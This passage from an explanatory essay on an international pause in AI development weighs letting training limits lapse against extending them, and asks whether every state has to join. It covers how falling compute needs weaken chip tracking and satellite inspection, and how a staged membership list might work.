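If the limits lapsed in month 15 instead, the race would resume with 5.7 times as much computing power as when the pause began, at Gan's assumed rate of growth. A safer default might be to continue the limits for a fixed period, with stricter inspections and no new chips. That would give the parties time to reach agreement without a secret advance becoming easier each month.

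### Should every state have to join?

The best argument for requiring every state to join is that inspectors cannot enter a country that has not joined. A party could hide its own project there, or researchers could move there to continue banned work. Barnett thinks governments could manage a few uncooperative states with economic pressure or threats of force, but that enough untracked chips in those states could make tracking impossible. The danger grows as training becomes cheaper. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous system, a developer in any country outside the agreement could build one and release it online for anyone to copy.

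The best argument against the requirement is that waiting weakens the inspections a pause depends on. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, a dangerous system that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 after two years. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips but not one with 1,100. If persuading the last few governments took two years, every state could end up in an agreement that none of them could verify. The requirement would also let a country with no AI industry block the start or the end of a pause over an unrelated dispute.

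The list of required states could instead grow as the danger spreads, much as the 1962 outline required more states to join at each stage. It could consist of every state with enough chips to break the training limit within, say, six months. With chips running at half their rated speed, breaking a limit of 10^27 calculations in that time would take about 130,000 H100s, which few countries have, while breaking a limit of 10^24 would take about 130, which a university might own.
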